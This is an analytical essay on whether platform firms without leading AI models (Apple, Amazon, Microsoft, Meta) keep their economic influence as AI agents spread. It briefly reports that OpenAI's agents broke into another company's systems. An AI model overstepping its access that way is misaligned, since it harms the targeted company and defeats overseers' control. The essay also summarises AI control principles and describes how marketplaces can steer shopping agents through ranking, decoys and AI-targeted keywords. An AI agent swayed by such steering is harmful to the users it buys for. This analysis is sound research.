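# Technology platforms that do not lead in AI, and their influence if AI becomes transformative

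## Which companies are meant, and what transformative AI would change

Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are platform firms, meaning they run services that connect other parties. App makers reach phone owners through Apple's App Store, merchants reach shoppers through Amazon's marketplace, and advertisers reach the public through Meta's Facebook and Instagram. These firms are among the largest companies in the world, and their size gives them influence with governments as well as in markets. They mostly do not build the strongest AI models. Those come from frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train models at or near the highest capability available. People disagree about whether the platform firms would keep their economic and political influence if AI came to do a large share of the economy's work, and much of the disagreement stems from how these firms make their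 money.

### How a platform earns from one purchase

Suppose a runner sees a pair of $100 shoes in an Instagram advertisement, then buys them from an independent merchant in the Amazon app on an iPhone. Apple already earned its money when the runner bought the phone. Meta charges the shoe brand for the advertisement. Amazon charges the merchant a commission of 8 to 15 percent on most kinds of goods, so it may keep about $15. The merchant may also have paid Amazon to show the shoes near the top of the search results, and Amazon collects a subscription fee if the runner belongs to Prime. Apple takes no App Store commission on the shoes because it exempts physical goods. If the runner had bought a training plan inside an app instead, Apple could have kept up to 30 percent.

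The companies differ a good deal in how much they earn from commissions, advertising, subscriptions and device sales. Meta gets almost all its revenue from advertising, and Apple gets about half of its revenue from the iPhone. Microsoft sells subscriptions to its office software and rents out computing power. Salesforce makes software that many companies use to keep customer records, and has traditionally charged for each employee who uses it. Tencent runs WeChat, the app most people in China use to chat, pay and shop, and earns money from games, payments and advertising.

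### Why customers stay

Network effects and switching costs explain most of the staying power of these businesses. A service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* gives the standard example of people staying on Facebook because their friends are there. On a marketplace, the effect runs between two groups, because merchants and shoppers each go where the other is. A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or data by changing supplier. Someone who leaves the iPhone for an Android phone has to buy some apps again and learn a new system, even if their friends don't care which phone they use.

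AI models on their own have low switching costs and weak network effects. A company that uses a model through a programming interface sends text and gets text back, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe a change of provider as no more than a change of configuration. Switching can take more work than that. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that when OpenAI changed the interface to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications that relied on it faced costly migrations. Still, a software team can do that work once, and it doesn't depend on other people switching at the same time.

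People may find it harder to switch assistants than to switch the models underneath them. To act for someone, an assistant needs personal context, meaning their messages, calendar, purchases, location and files. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun argues that an AI service is much harder to leave than a chatbot once it has built up a detailed picture of someone's preferences and works through their bank, calendar and email. This is a forecast, since such services were only months old when von Thun wrote, but the mechanism is familiar. If it holds, the company that keeps the personal context benefits from the lock-in, and that need not be the company that trained the model.

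A third advantage of the platforms is distribution, or control over how products reach users. Google has for years paid Apple to be the default search engine in the iPhone's browser, although users can choose another in the settings. The payments make sense only because most people keep the default. Platforms now have the same advantage with AI products. According to von Thun, Google bundles its Gemini assistant with Search and Android, Meta bundles its Muse agent with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office. A start-up with an equally good assistant has to persuade each user to seek it out.

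### Agents and transformative AI

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user, such as buying goods or sending email, rather than only answering questions. Amazon used much the same definition when it introduced a tool for building agents in 2025. It described how a developer could split an errand into small commands, such as search and checkout, and attach instructions to them. One of its sample instructions was "don't accept the insurance upsell". This is a notable example from a retailer, because many sellers make part of their profit from such add-ons, and hurried shoppers often click on them.

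Agents were unreliable back then. Von Thun recounts that by late 2026 they had quickly gone from struggling to open browser links to buying products, sending emails and making reservations. Some agents work without a prompt. At its 2026 developer conference, Microsoft introduced Scout, which runs in the background in Teams and Outlook. According to The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026), Scout arranges meetings across time zones, prepares briefing papers, flags stalled decisions and builds up a memory of how its user works.

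An AI agent could change which companies earn money from the runner's $100 purchase. The runner asks for wide-fitting shoes under $100 by Friday, and the agent compares shops, reads the reviews, picks a pair and pays. Nobody has looked at the Instagram advertisement or the paid place in Amazon's search results, so those two sources of income are in doubt. Amazon still earns its commission if the agent orders there, but not if the agent finds the same shoes cheaper on the brand's own site. Apple has already earned its money from selling the phone. A firm's exposure to agents therefore depends heavily on its mix of income, and agents are a greater risk to an advertising business than to a device maker, unless the advertising business runs the agent itself.

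Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In the countries it reached, that revolution moved most workers out of farming and turned barely noticeable growth in income per person into a steady yearly rise. Besides running errands, AI on that scale would do much of the paid work on both sides of a platform. The merchant's pricing, advertising and customer service would also run on AI, and a sale might be an exchange between two AI agents that no person watches. Software would also be far cheaper to write, which would affect how hard a platform is to copy.

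Nothing on that scale had happened by 2026. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite that year's Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, which found that agents did less than 10% of the activity in nearly all business functions. They doubt that better models would change this quickly, because intelligence is not scarce in most organizations. For example, a tax authority can already use AI to cross-check files for fraud, but every decision against a taxpayer needs a legal justification and may be appealed, and a better model would do little to change that. As a precedent, they note that the United States spent $27 billion from 2009 on digitizing hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their working day on those records.

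These obstacles are a good reason to expect delay, but a weaker guide to what happens afterwards, because AI still held up by them would not be transformative. The question about the platforms is who would hold the valuable positions once the obstacles had been overcome, whether because old organizations rebuilt themselves around AI or because new ones replaced them. Evidence from 2026 is useful here because agents that fall well short of transformative AI can already shift some of those positions.

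### The layers between a chip and a user

When the runner speaks to an agent, the request relies on technology from several companies. The bottom layer is the chips, most of which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. Supply is tight. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that AI chips took 9 percent of the output of one of TSMC's advanced production processes in 2025 and were projected to take 60 percent in 2026. The next layer is the cloud, the data centers whose computing power companies rent out to others. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity, according to a Brookings estimate.

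The model, which is the trained AI system itself, runs on the cloud. The assistant or agent is the product around the model. It holds the user's personal context and calls on other services. Next comes the application or shop that carries out the task, such as Amazon's marketplace or a bank's app, and last the user. When people buy something today, they use the shop's app directly. An agent comes between the user and the shop, and the user may stop seeing the shop at all, just as they already don't see the chips and the cloud.

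The table shows where seven companies stood on these layers in late 2026. Google is there for comparison.

| Company | Chips and cloud | Model | Assistant or agent | Application, shop or device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Own chips for its devices; no cloud for rent | Smaller models of its own, with Google's Gemini for Siri | Siri | iPhone, Mac, App Store |
| Amazon | Trainium chips; the largest cloud, AWS | Nova and Ergo; sells Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | Alexa+ | Marketplace, Prime |
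| Microsoft | Maia chips; Azure cloud | MAI family; also uses OpenAI's models | Copilot, Scout | Windows, Office, Teams |
| Meta | Own data centers, mainly for its own use | Muse family | Muse, Meta AI | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| Google | Own AI chips; Google Cloud | Gemini | Gemini, Gemini Spark | Search, Android, YouTube |
| Salesforce | Mostly rents from cloud firms | Mostly other companies' models | Agentforce | Customer records, Slack |
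| Tencent | Tencent Cloud; buys most of its AI chips | Hunyuan family | Yuanbao | WeChat, games |

All seven have an assistant of some kind and an application that people already use. They differ most in the model column, which changed a great deal during 2026.

### Why "non-frontier" is a matter of degree

Meta is the hardest company to classify. In the spring of 2026 it was plainly behind. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented a model that was small by design, with larger ones to follow. Before those arrived, Garicano and Saa-Requejo cited Meta as a company that struggled to keep up with the frontier even with almost unlimited money. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced two models trained at a gigawatt-scale data center, fourteen months after the company began rebuilding its AI work from the ground up.

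The stronger of the pair, Muse Wonder Full, did well on the Intelligence Index, a combined score for knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It scored 56, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. By this measure, Meta was a frontier developer that month, ahead of Google. But a gap of a few points does not mean much. The index has since changed, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* later put the same OpenAI model at 57. OpenAI has also replaced that model. It seems fairest to call Meta a platform firm with a model close to the frontier that may or may not stay there.

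Microsoft is further behind and has competed on price. Its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, came out in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* (2026) relays Microsoft's claim that the model equaled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test. The Decoder, looking at the published results as a whole, placed it about level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from late 2025. In November, Microsoft's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claimed that a newer coding model delivered 96 percent of the performance of Opus 5.5 at 5 percent of the price. Microsoft is pursuing frontier models as a separate project. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, has said that its language models would need another year or two to reach the frontier, as TNW's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet*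 reports.

Amazon's position is similar, though it is more open about the gap. In December 2026 it released Ergo, an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. On Amazon's own programming test, Ergo solved 65.4 percent of the tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 85.3 percent, but Opus 5.5 took about three and a half times as long and cost about ten times as much per task, according to Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026). Amazon calls Ergo a first step toward more capable frontier models, Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports. Amazon also earns money from other companies' best models. Of the 83 models for sale on its cloud service Amazon Bedrock, the three strongest come from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Artificial Analysis' *Amazon Bedrock*.

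These figures are hard to compare because each company picked its own test, and a model that gets 96 percent of the score for a twentieth of the price may fail on the tasks customers would pay most for. They do show that Microsoft and Amazon have something to fall back on if a supplier raises its prices or withdraws. Apple and Salesforce have less. Google needs no outside supplier, since it trains frontier models and also owns Search, Android and a cloud. Its results are therefore little evidence of how a platform fares without a leading model, but they are a useful comparison, because if Google does well and Apple does badly, the model probably made the difference.

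### Who stands next to the user

For twenty years, companies that ran search engines, app stores, news feeds and online shops could charge everyone who wanted to appear on them. When an AI agent searches, chooses and buys for a person, whoever runs the agent can decide which shops it visits and which offers it passes on. von Thun expects a dominant agent between buyers and sellers to charge commissions and gather commercial data much as today's platforms do. Whatever the firms say they want from AI, much therefore depends on whether users deal directly with the company that owns the phone, shop or social network, or with the company that trained the model.

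One view is that the owners of distribution keep the gains, because models become interchangeable while access to billions of users does not. A second is that AI developers displace the platforms by taking over the direct relationship with users, and the platforms become suppliers that users hardly notice. A third is that platforms and AI developers integrate so closely, through licences, shareholdings, cloud contracts or mergers, that they share the leading position.

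## What the platform companies say they want from AI

Executives at Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all describe a future in which AI spreads through the economy, with their own company's products as the way people reach it. They say this mostly on earnings calls, in interviews and in essays on social media, where they are trying to persuade investors and customers. Their statements are still a fair guide to the position each firm means to defend, especially when read alongside its current revenue sources and how much it is spending.

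### Apple: a reason to buy the next phone

In November 2026 Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, told analysts that AI gives customers a "compelling reason" to upgrade or to switch to Apple, as Gulf News reported in *Apple surpasses expectations but AI costs cloud holiday sales outlook*. In the quarter that ended in September, the iPhone brought in $57.6 billion of Apple's $114.5 billion revenue, according to TheWrap, and services such as iCloud, Apple Music and the App Store brought in another $31.6 billion. Most people buy those services because they own an Apple device. Apple can therefore profit from AI without charging for it, as long as the AI makes people want the phone.

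Apple's selling point is privacy. Siri AI, the assistant it relaunched in 2026, draws on a user's personal context. Requests too demanding for the phone go to Private Cloud Compute, servers where Apple says it neither keeps personal data nor can read it, according to Observer. There may be a market for this. Observer cites a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which 76 percent of American adults who don't use AI gave privacy as a concern. But people who say they worry about privacy don't always choose products accordingly, and Meta has signed up millions of users for an agent that reads their email.

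Apple's decision to let any app developer use the AI model that runs on the phone fits what the company says it wants. The model works offline and gives people a reason to own a recent iPhone. Its decision to run its most capable cloud model in Google's data centers, under a wider contract with Google, fits less well. Apple says its privacy protections extend there, and they may well hold, but customers' requests to that model now pass through the data centers of a company that earns most of its revenue from advertising.

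Cheap and plentiful models would suit Apple. The danger for Apple is that a good assistant will work equally well on any phone, or on another company's device. OpenAI is developing its own hardware, and Apple sued it in July 2026, alleging that it had stolen trade secrets to do so.

### Amazon: many models, rented from one place

Amazon makes most of its profit from its cloud business, AWS, although its shops bring in most of its sales. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS earned $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion operating income in the third quarter of 2026, on less than a quarter of the company's sales.

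Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy expects six to eight frontier models of about equal strength to exist within two or three years, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of Amazon's October call with investors. Most companies would use several of them, sometimes within one application. That would suit AWS very well, because companies would need one place to find all the models, and Amazon offers that in Bedrock. Jassy said Bedrock could grow as large as EC2, the computing rental service on which Amazon built its cloud.

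Amazon has acted on this forecast. In the months before the call, it expanded Bedrock with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. By the same reasoning, AWS would suffer if a single developer got so far ahead that companies wanted only its model. That developer could sell to them directly, or decide how much of the price a cloud company keeps.

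Jassy's welcome for everyone's AI does not extend to Amazon's store. In September Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from the store, where advertising is a $68.6 billion business (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). Amazon listed Meta among its new cloud agreements that same quarter.

### Microsoft: control over models it did not make

Microsoft's leaders have written the most about what they fear. In June 2026 chief executive Satya Nadella warned of a future in which "a handful of AI providers capture most economic value", as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Satya Nadella warns “hollows out entire industries*. In July he gave a reason this might happen in his essay "The Reverse Information Paradox".

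PPC Land (2026) explains that the title refers to the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose 1962 paper is Nadella's starting point. Arrow observed that a buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, and that a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay, so the seller bears the risk. Nadella argues that with AI the buyer bears the risk, because a model becomes really useful to a company only when employees show it how the company works, through their questions, documents and corrections. The company therefore gives the AI developer know-how as well as money.

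That would threaten Microsoft's income from office software. If employees took their work to Anthropic's or OpenAI's assistant, and that assistant gradually learned how the company runs, Office might become little more than a place to keep files. *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger* (2026), a commentary on the essay, finds the reasoning sound but calls Nadella the chief executive with the most to lose if that knowledge ends up outside Microsoft's cloud. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* adds that Microsoft helped to create the dependence by selling OpenAI's models to the same customers for years.

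In October Nadella turned to security. He argued that companies should treat any advanced model as an insider risk, the term for an employee with access to important systems who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. Companies already limit what such people can open, log what they do and can cut off their access. NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) lists the seven principles that Nadella drew from this:

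- use more than one model for any important outcome;
- keep a record of every meaningful action that people can read and that nobody can alter;
- test the whole system continually, including against attacks;
- decide outside the model what it may access and do;
- check the model's work without relying on the model;
- contain it from the start, with a way for an authorized person to stop it mid-task;
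- tell those affected when it fails.

Nadella summed up the aim as a need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). This is sensible security advice, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems only three months before. It also describes what Microsoft sells. Many companies already use its software to manage employees' identities, permissions and files, and could use it to manage AI agents too. Under Nadella's scheme, customers could replace the model while staying with the company that runs the controls.

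Microsoft has applied some of the same thinking to its own models in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September. The code grew out of an approach that Suleyman set out in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). It requires Microsoft's models to accept any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down. The code takes precedence over the policies of the company that deploys the model, which in turn take precedence over the user's instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). A model should fail a task rather than break a rule, and Microsoft accepts a narrower system in return for control, as Digital Trends reported in *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. The code also states that the models are not conscious and rejects the idea that they might have rights. Anthropic,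 by contrast, says it is deeply uncertain about the moral status of its models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*.

These rules suit a company that sells to employers, who want tools that obey them. Microsoft would also give up less capability by following them than Anthropic or OpenAI would, since its models were still behind the frontier. But the draft is specific enough for outsiders to check the models against it later, unlike most statements of this kind.

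Microsoft's choice of models for its own assistant is consistent with what it says it wants. Business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot can choose between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude, so they need not depend on one supplier (Windows Latest, 2026). The timing of the code is less consistent. Microsoft plans to use it in development only from 2027, but it released another set of models in November 2026, two months after declaring that people matter more than AI.

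### Meta: an agent for everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calls his aim "personal superintelligence". In October he described it as a highly capable agent for every person that understands their goals and helps achieve them, according to Infobae's *Meta ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026). Meta launched the first version, Muse, in the United States and Canada in September. Within about six weeks, more than 10 million people had set it up and a quarter of them were using it daily. Zuckerberg wants billions of Muses in a single network, where they could work together on behalf of people and businesses.

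Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising, which brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the German stock analysis *Meta-Aktie* (2026). Advertising depends on people spending time in Meta's apps, and a good agent saves people time. Zuckerberg therefore plans to charge merchants a fee on purchases that Muse makes and heavier users a subscription, and he expects Muse eventually to earn more per American user than Facebook and Instagram do, as Engadget reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*.

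Meta would suffer most if people used another company's agent for errands and in their spare time. It is more exposed to this risk than Apple because it makes no phone, and most people use its apps on devices that run Apple's or Google's software. This helps explain why Zuckerberg describes Muse as central to Meta's smart glasses, which Meta controls.

Offering Muse free to most users fits the promise of an agent for everyone. The merchant fee is harder to reconcile with an agent that serves its user's goals. The fee would do little harm if every shop paid the same rate, but if some paid more, Meta would earn more when Muse chose those shops, whether or not they suited the user.

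### What the spending bets on

Capital spending, the money a company puts into lasting assets such as data centers and chips, is a useful check on these statements because it is hard to reverse. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* reports that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Gulf News gives forecasts for Microsoft and for Google's parent company, Alphabet. It also reports that analysts had expected Apple to spend about $11 billion in its financial year, but Apple spent $9 billion, according to Observer.

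| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | Companies keep renting more computing power, for many different models |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | Google's own models, its cloud and its search business all gain from AI |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Companies run AI in its cloud and its office software, whoever made the model |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Better advertising and Muse repay data centers built mainly for Meta itself |
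| Apple | $9 billion (year to September) | Good models stay available from other companies at a fair price |

The figures don't measure AI spending exactly. Amazon's includes robots and satellites. Apple's leaves out research and development, on which it spent $45.8 billion in the same year, about a third more than the year before. It also leaves out the cloud costs of Siri AI, which Apple counts as a running expense. Even so, Amazon's figure is more than twenty times Apple's, and accounting differences don't explain a gap that size.

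Apple is betting that it won't need to own the best AI models. If models stay interchangeable, it will have saved a lot of money. If the best models become scarce, or their developers prefer to put them in their own devices rather than Apple's, Apple will have few data centers of its own, and building more would take years.

Amazon's cloud business had $578 billion in unfilled orders, and Jassy expected spending to rise significantly again in 2027. Amazon still spent $42.4 billion more in twelve months than its operations brought in. Some of its cloud customers are AI developers, including OpenAI, so Amazon depends partly on their success. It has also invested in Anthropic.

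Microsoft's figure is the hardest to interpret because a company might spend $170 billion just to rent out computers, or to train frontier models. Suleyman says Microsoft intends to do both. He has said it needs to be "self-sufficient in AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*.

Meta has taken the largest risk for its size, because it has no large cloud business that could rent out any computers it ends up not needing. In an October interview about Meta's new models, Zuckerberg recalled committing $100 billion or $200 billion before the company had seen what its researchers would produce. Meta (2026) reported that its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell from 40 percent to 20 percent in a year, although a large legal charge explains much of the drop. The company also spent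 more cash than it took in for the first time in over a decade. Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026) reports that Meta launched a sale of about $35 billion in shares and had committed to about $825 billion of future spending.

### Do the stated aims predict what the firms do?

The executives may mean what they say, in which case their stated aims are a guide to what their firms will do, or they may be praising whatever kind of AI would protect their firms' existing income. Either way, the firms would usually act the same. Apple, for example, would promote private AI on the phone whether its executives cared about privacy or only about selling phones. The informative cases are those in which a firm's stated aim conflicts with its income.

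Amazon's blocking of Muse is one of them. A company committed to letting customers use whichever AI they like would have let them shop with Muse, but Amazon protected its own shop. The forecasts are also suspiciously convenient, because each executive predicts a world in which his own company keeps its place. Jassy expects six to eight comparable models, Nadella advises companies never to depend on one, and Zuckerberg argues that no single winner will take the whole AI market. Their confidence is weak evidence for these forecasts, though they may still be right. In the autumn of 2026, the best models from four developers were within a few points of one another on the Intelligence Index.

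Meta is the best case for taking the companies' words seriously. If Zuckerberg had only wanted to protect advertising, he could have licensed a model, as Apple did, for a small fraction of the money. Instead he is spending billions on a product that could draw people away from the pages where the advertisements appear. On the second reading, Muse is insurance against losing those people to a rival's agent. That is plausible, but if both blocking agents and building them count as protecting income, the theory can explain anything. It needs to be clear whether the income is this year's or the next decade's. Amazon seems to be protecting its shop's income this year and Meta its income over the next decade, perhaps because Zuckerberg controls the company's votes and can wait longer than most chief executives.

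Microsoft provides some evidence for each reading. Suleyman's talk of self-sufficiency was followed by a run of new Microsoft models in 2026, though buying from OpenAI alone would have been easier. But Nadella's warnings became much louder once the AI developers were competing for his own customers. Nolan (2026) observed that these warnings were part of a wider turn among technology executives that summer. The code of conduct will be a better test than either, because following it could cost Microsoft sales. If its models refuse work in 2027 that a competitor's would do, and Microsoft accepts the loss, the code will have predicted its conduct.

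## The view that owners of distribution keep the gains

If Andy Jassy is right that no AI developer will pull far ahead of the others, there is a good economic reason to expect companies like Amazon to keep most of the gains. The economist David Teece published the argument in 1986 to explain why inventors often earn little from inventions that make other companies rich.

### Who profits from an invention that others can copy

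One of Teece's cases in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, is the CT scanner. The British company EMI brought it to the United States in 1973 but could not provide enough of the training and repairs that hospitals needed for such a complicated machine. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced hospital equipment, and they could take a scanner apart and copy its main features. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead. The next year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention, and another company had to rescue EMI.

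Teece's explanation starts with how easily others can copy an invention. Protection is tight when a patent or secret prevents copying, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and loose when anyone who sees the idea can use it, as with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints. An inventor with tight protection has time to build or buy what Teece calls complementary assets, the other things the product needs, such as factories, repair staff and sales channels. If protection is loose, the inventor has to race imitators for them.

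A complementary asset gives its owner more bargaining power when inventors have few alternatives. The inventor of a new running shoe can have it made in many factories, so no single factory can demand much, but a company that alone controls a sales channel can demand more. Teece writes that if established firms had an airtight monopoly over such assets and the invention were easy to copy, "all of the profits" could go to them. He saw something like this in the 1980s, when personal computer makers were competing for shelf space in a few retail chains. He quotes one person in the industry as saying that "the point of distribution is where the profit and the power are".

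Complementary assets matter little while companies are still trying out different versions of a product, because nobody knows which version to build factories and sales networks around. They become decisive once one design has won and companies compete on price. Chatbots may have reached that point by 2026, but personal agents, which were much newer, probably had not.

### Applying the argument to AI

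Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's argument to generative AI. They think patents do little to protect a model. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a public 2017 paper. Secrecy works better, because developers can keep a model's trained parameters private and because people learn much of the skill of training models on the job.

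But secrets get out. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to its Llama model, someone put the parameters online. By the end of that year, by the three scholars' count, 30 percent of the new language models from start-ups and universities were built on Llama or its direct descendants. They conclude that secrecy gives a company a head start, but control of complementary assets will keep rivals out for longer. They note that Google's search engine, Meta's social network and Amazon's shop all used technology that competitors understood well.

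Azoulay and colleagues' list of complementary assets fits the platform firms poorly, however. The six items are computing infrastructure, the ability to run a model for many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and feedback from users. A frontier developer can acquire most of these, and OpenAI and Anthropic have gone a long way toward doing so. Azoulay and colleagues mention distribution only briefly, observing that the owner of a browser or a messaging app can make its preferred model the default and improve the answers with people's location and browsing history. They predict that a few large companies will control the models while newcomers build applications on top, as in the smartphone industry, but OpenAI could be one of those few as easily as Microsoft.

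In *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, Teece (2018) calls AI an enabling technology, meaning one that many industries can build into their own products. He writes that the pioneers of such technologies typically get "only a tiny fraction of the value" because so much of the benefit arises in other companies' businesses. Another of his examples is the shipping container, which by one estimate raised the value of trade among 22 industrial countries by 1,240 percent between 1967 and 1982. But if AI transforms the whole economy, even a tiny fraction of the gains could make an AI developer larger than any of today's platforms.

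### Why similar models sell at close to cost

Suppose two developers offer a platform equally good models that each cost $20 per user to run. If one developer asks for $60, the other can win the contract at $55 and still earn $35 per user. The first then does better to offer $50 than to lose the customer. Both have a reason to keep cutting until the price is close to $20, below which they would lose money on every user. Because the $20 covers only running the model, this competition can push the price too low to repay what they spent on training.

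Real models are rarely exactly equal. Suppose a feature is worth $100 per user with the best model and $90 with the next best, and either model costs $20 per user to run. If the rival sells at cost, the platform can gain $70 by choosing it. The developer of the best model must leave the platform at least that much, so it can charge at most $30 and earn $10. If the next-best model makes the feature worth only $40, the platform would gain $20 from the rival, so the developer of the best model can charge up to $80 and earn $60.

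| Per user | Next-best model worth $90 | Next-best model worth $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Value with the best model | $100 | $100 |
| Platform's gain if it uses the rival at $20 | $70 | $20 |
| Highest price for the best model | $30 | $80 |
| Best developer earns, after $20 running cost | $10 | $60 |
| Platform keeps | $70 | $20 |

In general, if the feature is worth V₁ with the best model and V₂ with the next best, and running either costs c, the best model's developer earns V₁ − V₂ and the platform keeps V₂ − c. The platform has the same users and phones in both columns, and does well in one and badly in the other only because the value of its second choice differs.

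Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the AI market looks like the left-hand column and will stay that way. They describe developers as sandwiched between customers who can switch instantly and suppliers who each have a monopoly. Open-weight models limit what anyone can charge. In early 2026 the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens (word fragments), while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. The cheaper model holds down prices even for customers who never use it, because they could switch to it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reaches the same conclusion but adds that providers can still earn well from the services around a model.

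On the suppliers' side, chips are scarce, and AI may take 90 percent of TSMC's output on one advanced production process in 2027. Developers can't protect their profits by spending less, because their competitors would catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year since 2016.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo also use EMI as their example, but they say it fell because it put all its scanner revenue back into staying ahead, whereas Teece blames its lack of training and service staff. If Teece is right, a model developer could save itself by building or buying distribution, but if Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right, it could have excellent distribution and still spend all its revenue on staying ahead.

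Anthropic's accounts contain evidence for both sides. Garicano and Saa-Requejo noted that the company expected its first operating profit, about $559 million, in the second quarter of 2026 and a return to losses later in the year. In a November securities filing, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. That loss is consistent with a squeeze by suppliers. But revenue that quarter was $17 billion, about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, so customers were still willing to pay.

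Prices across the market are just as hard to interpret. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied sales of AI models to businesses through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and Microsoft's cloud. Some of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon. The paper found that the price of 2023's state-of-the-art performance had fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token barely changed because they kept moving to better models. Open-source models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores, yet had less than 30 percent of usage.

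Demirer and colleagues interpret their figures to mean that closed models are better in ways that tests miss. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, instead blames the difficulty of moving an application from one provider to another. His Brookings essay cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech that found closed models have about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. Under either explanation, many customers see the cheap model as a worse substitute than its test scores suggest. This doesn't rule out the left-hand column, since several closed models also compete with one another.

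Scarce computing power can also keep prices up. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a market in which a developer's share rises with the quality of its model and falls with its price. No developer wins every customer, because tastes differ, and none can serve more customers than its computers allow. Developers in this market still charge markups even under fierce price competition. In the example above, suppose the rival has chips for only half of the platform's users. For the other half, the platform must choose between the best model and no feature, so the best model's developer can charge far more than $30.

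### Who keeps the other $70

The platform keeps $70 in the example because the example treats it as the final customer. In practice the platform has its own customers, who may be able to switch to another product. Suppose an independent app offers the same feature, using the next-best model, at its cost of $20. The feature is worth $85 to users there instead of $90 because the app can't see their messages. Someone who buys the app is $65 better off, so the platform can charge at most $35 for its version with the best model. It pays the developer $30 and keeps $5. The developer still earns $10, and users gain $65.

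The platform therefore earns only what its own assets add, just as the developer earns only what its model adds. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect competition to pass most of the new value to users, and much of the rest to go to companies that reorganize their work around AI, which could include a machine-tool maker. Their theses give good reasons to think that AI developers will earn less than investors hope, but they don't show that Apple or Meta will earn more, which is a serious gap in the case for the platforms. Microsoft has a somewhat better claim to the gains, because it sells software to the companies that are reorganizing.

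To keep more than $5, a platform needs something that the independent app can't get elsewhere. For Apple, one such asset is the App Store, since Apple can take a commission when someone buys a subscription to another company's assistant inside an iPhone app. Personal context may be another, if the platform can keep other companies from getting it. A shop also has an advantage because it decides what an agent sees.

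### How a platform can steer another company's agent

When an agent looks for running shoes on a marketplace, the marketplace's software first retrieves a few products out of millions and ranks them. The agent may ignore banner advertisements, but it has to read the list in some order, and the order affects what it picks. In a benchmark of shopping agents, Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the list 77 percent of the time, and models from OpenAI and Google behaved similarly. A paid place near the top of the results might therefore keep some of its value even when no person sees it.

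Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated how a platform and its sellers might exploit this weakness. The market had one platform, one AI shopping agent and six sellers, whose products ranged from very good to not worth their price. The platform chose how much its ranking depended on sellers' payments rather than quality, which products got a badge such as "Top Pick", and whether to show a decoy, an unattractive product that makes another look better. Sellers chose how much to pay for prominence and how aggressively to promote their products in descriptions, for example with keywords aimed at AI systems.

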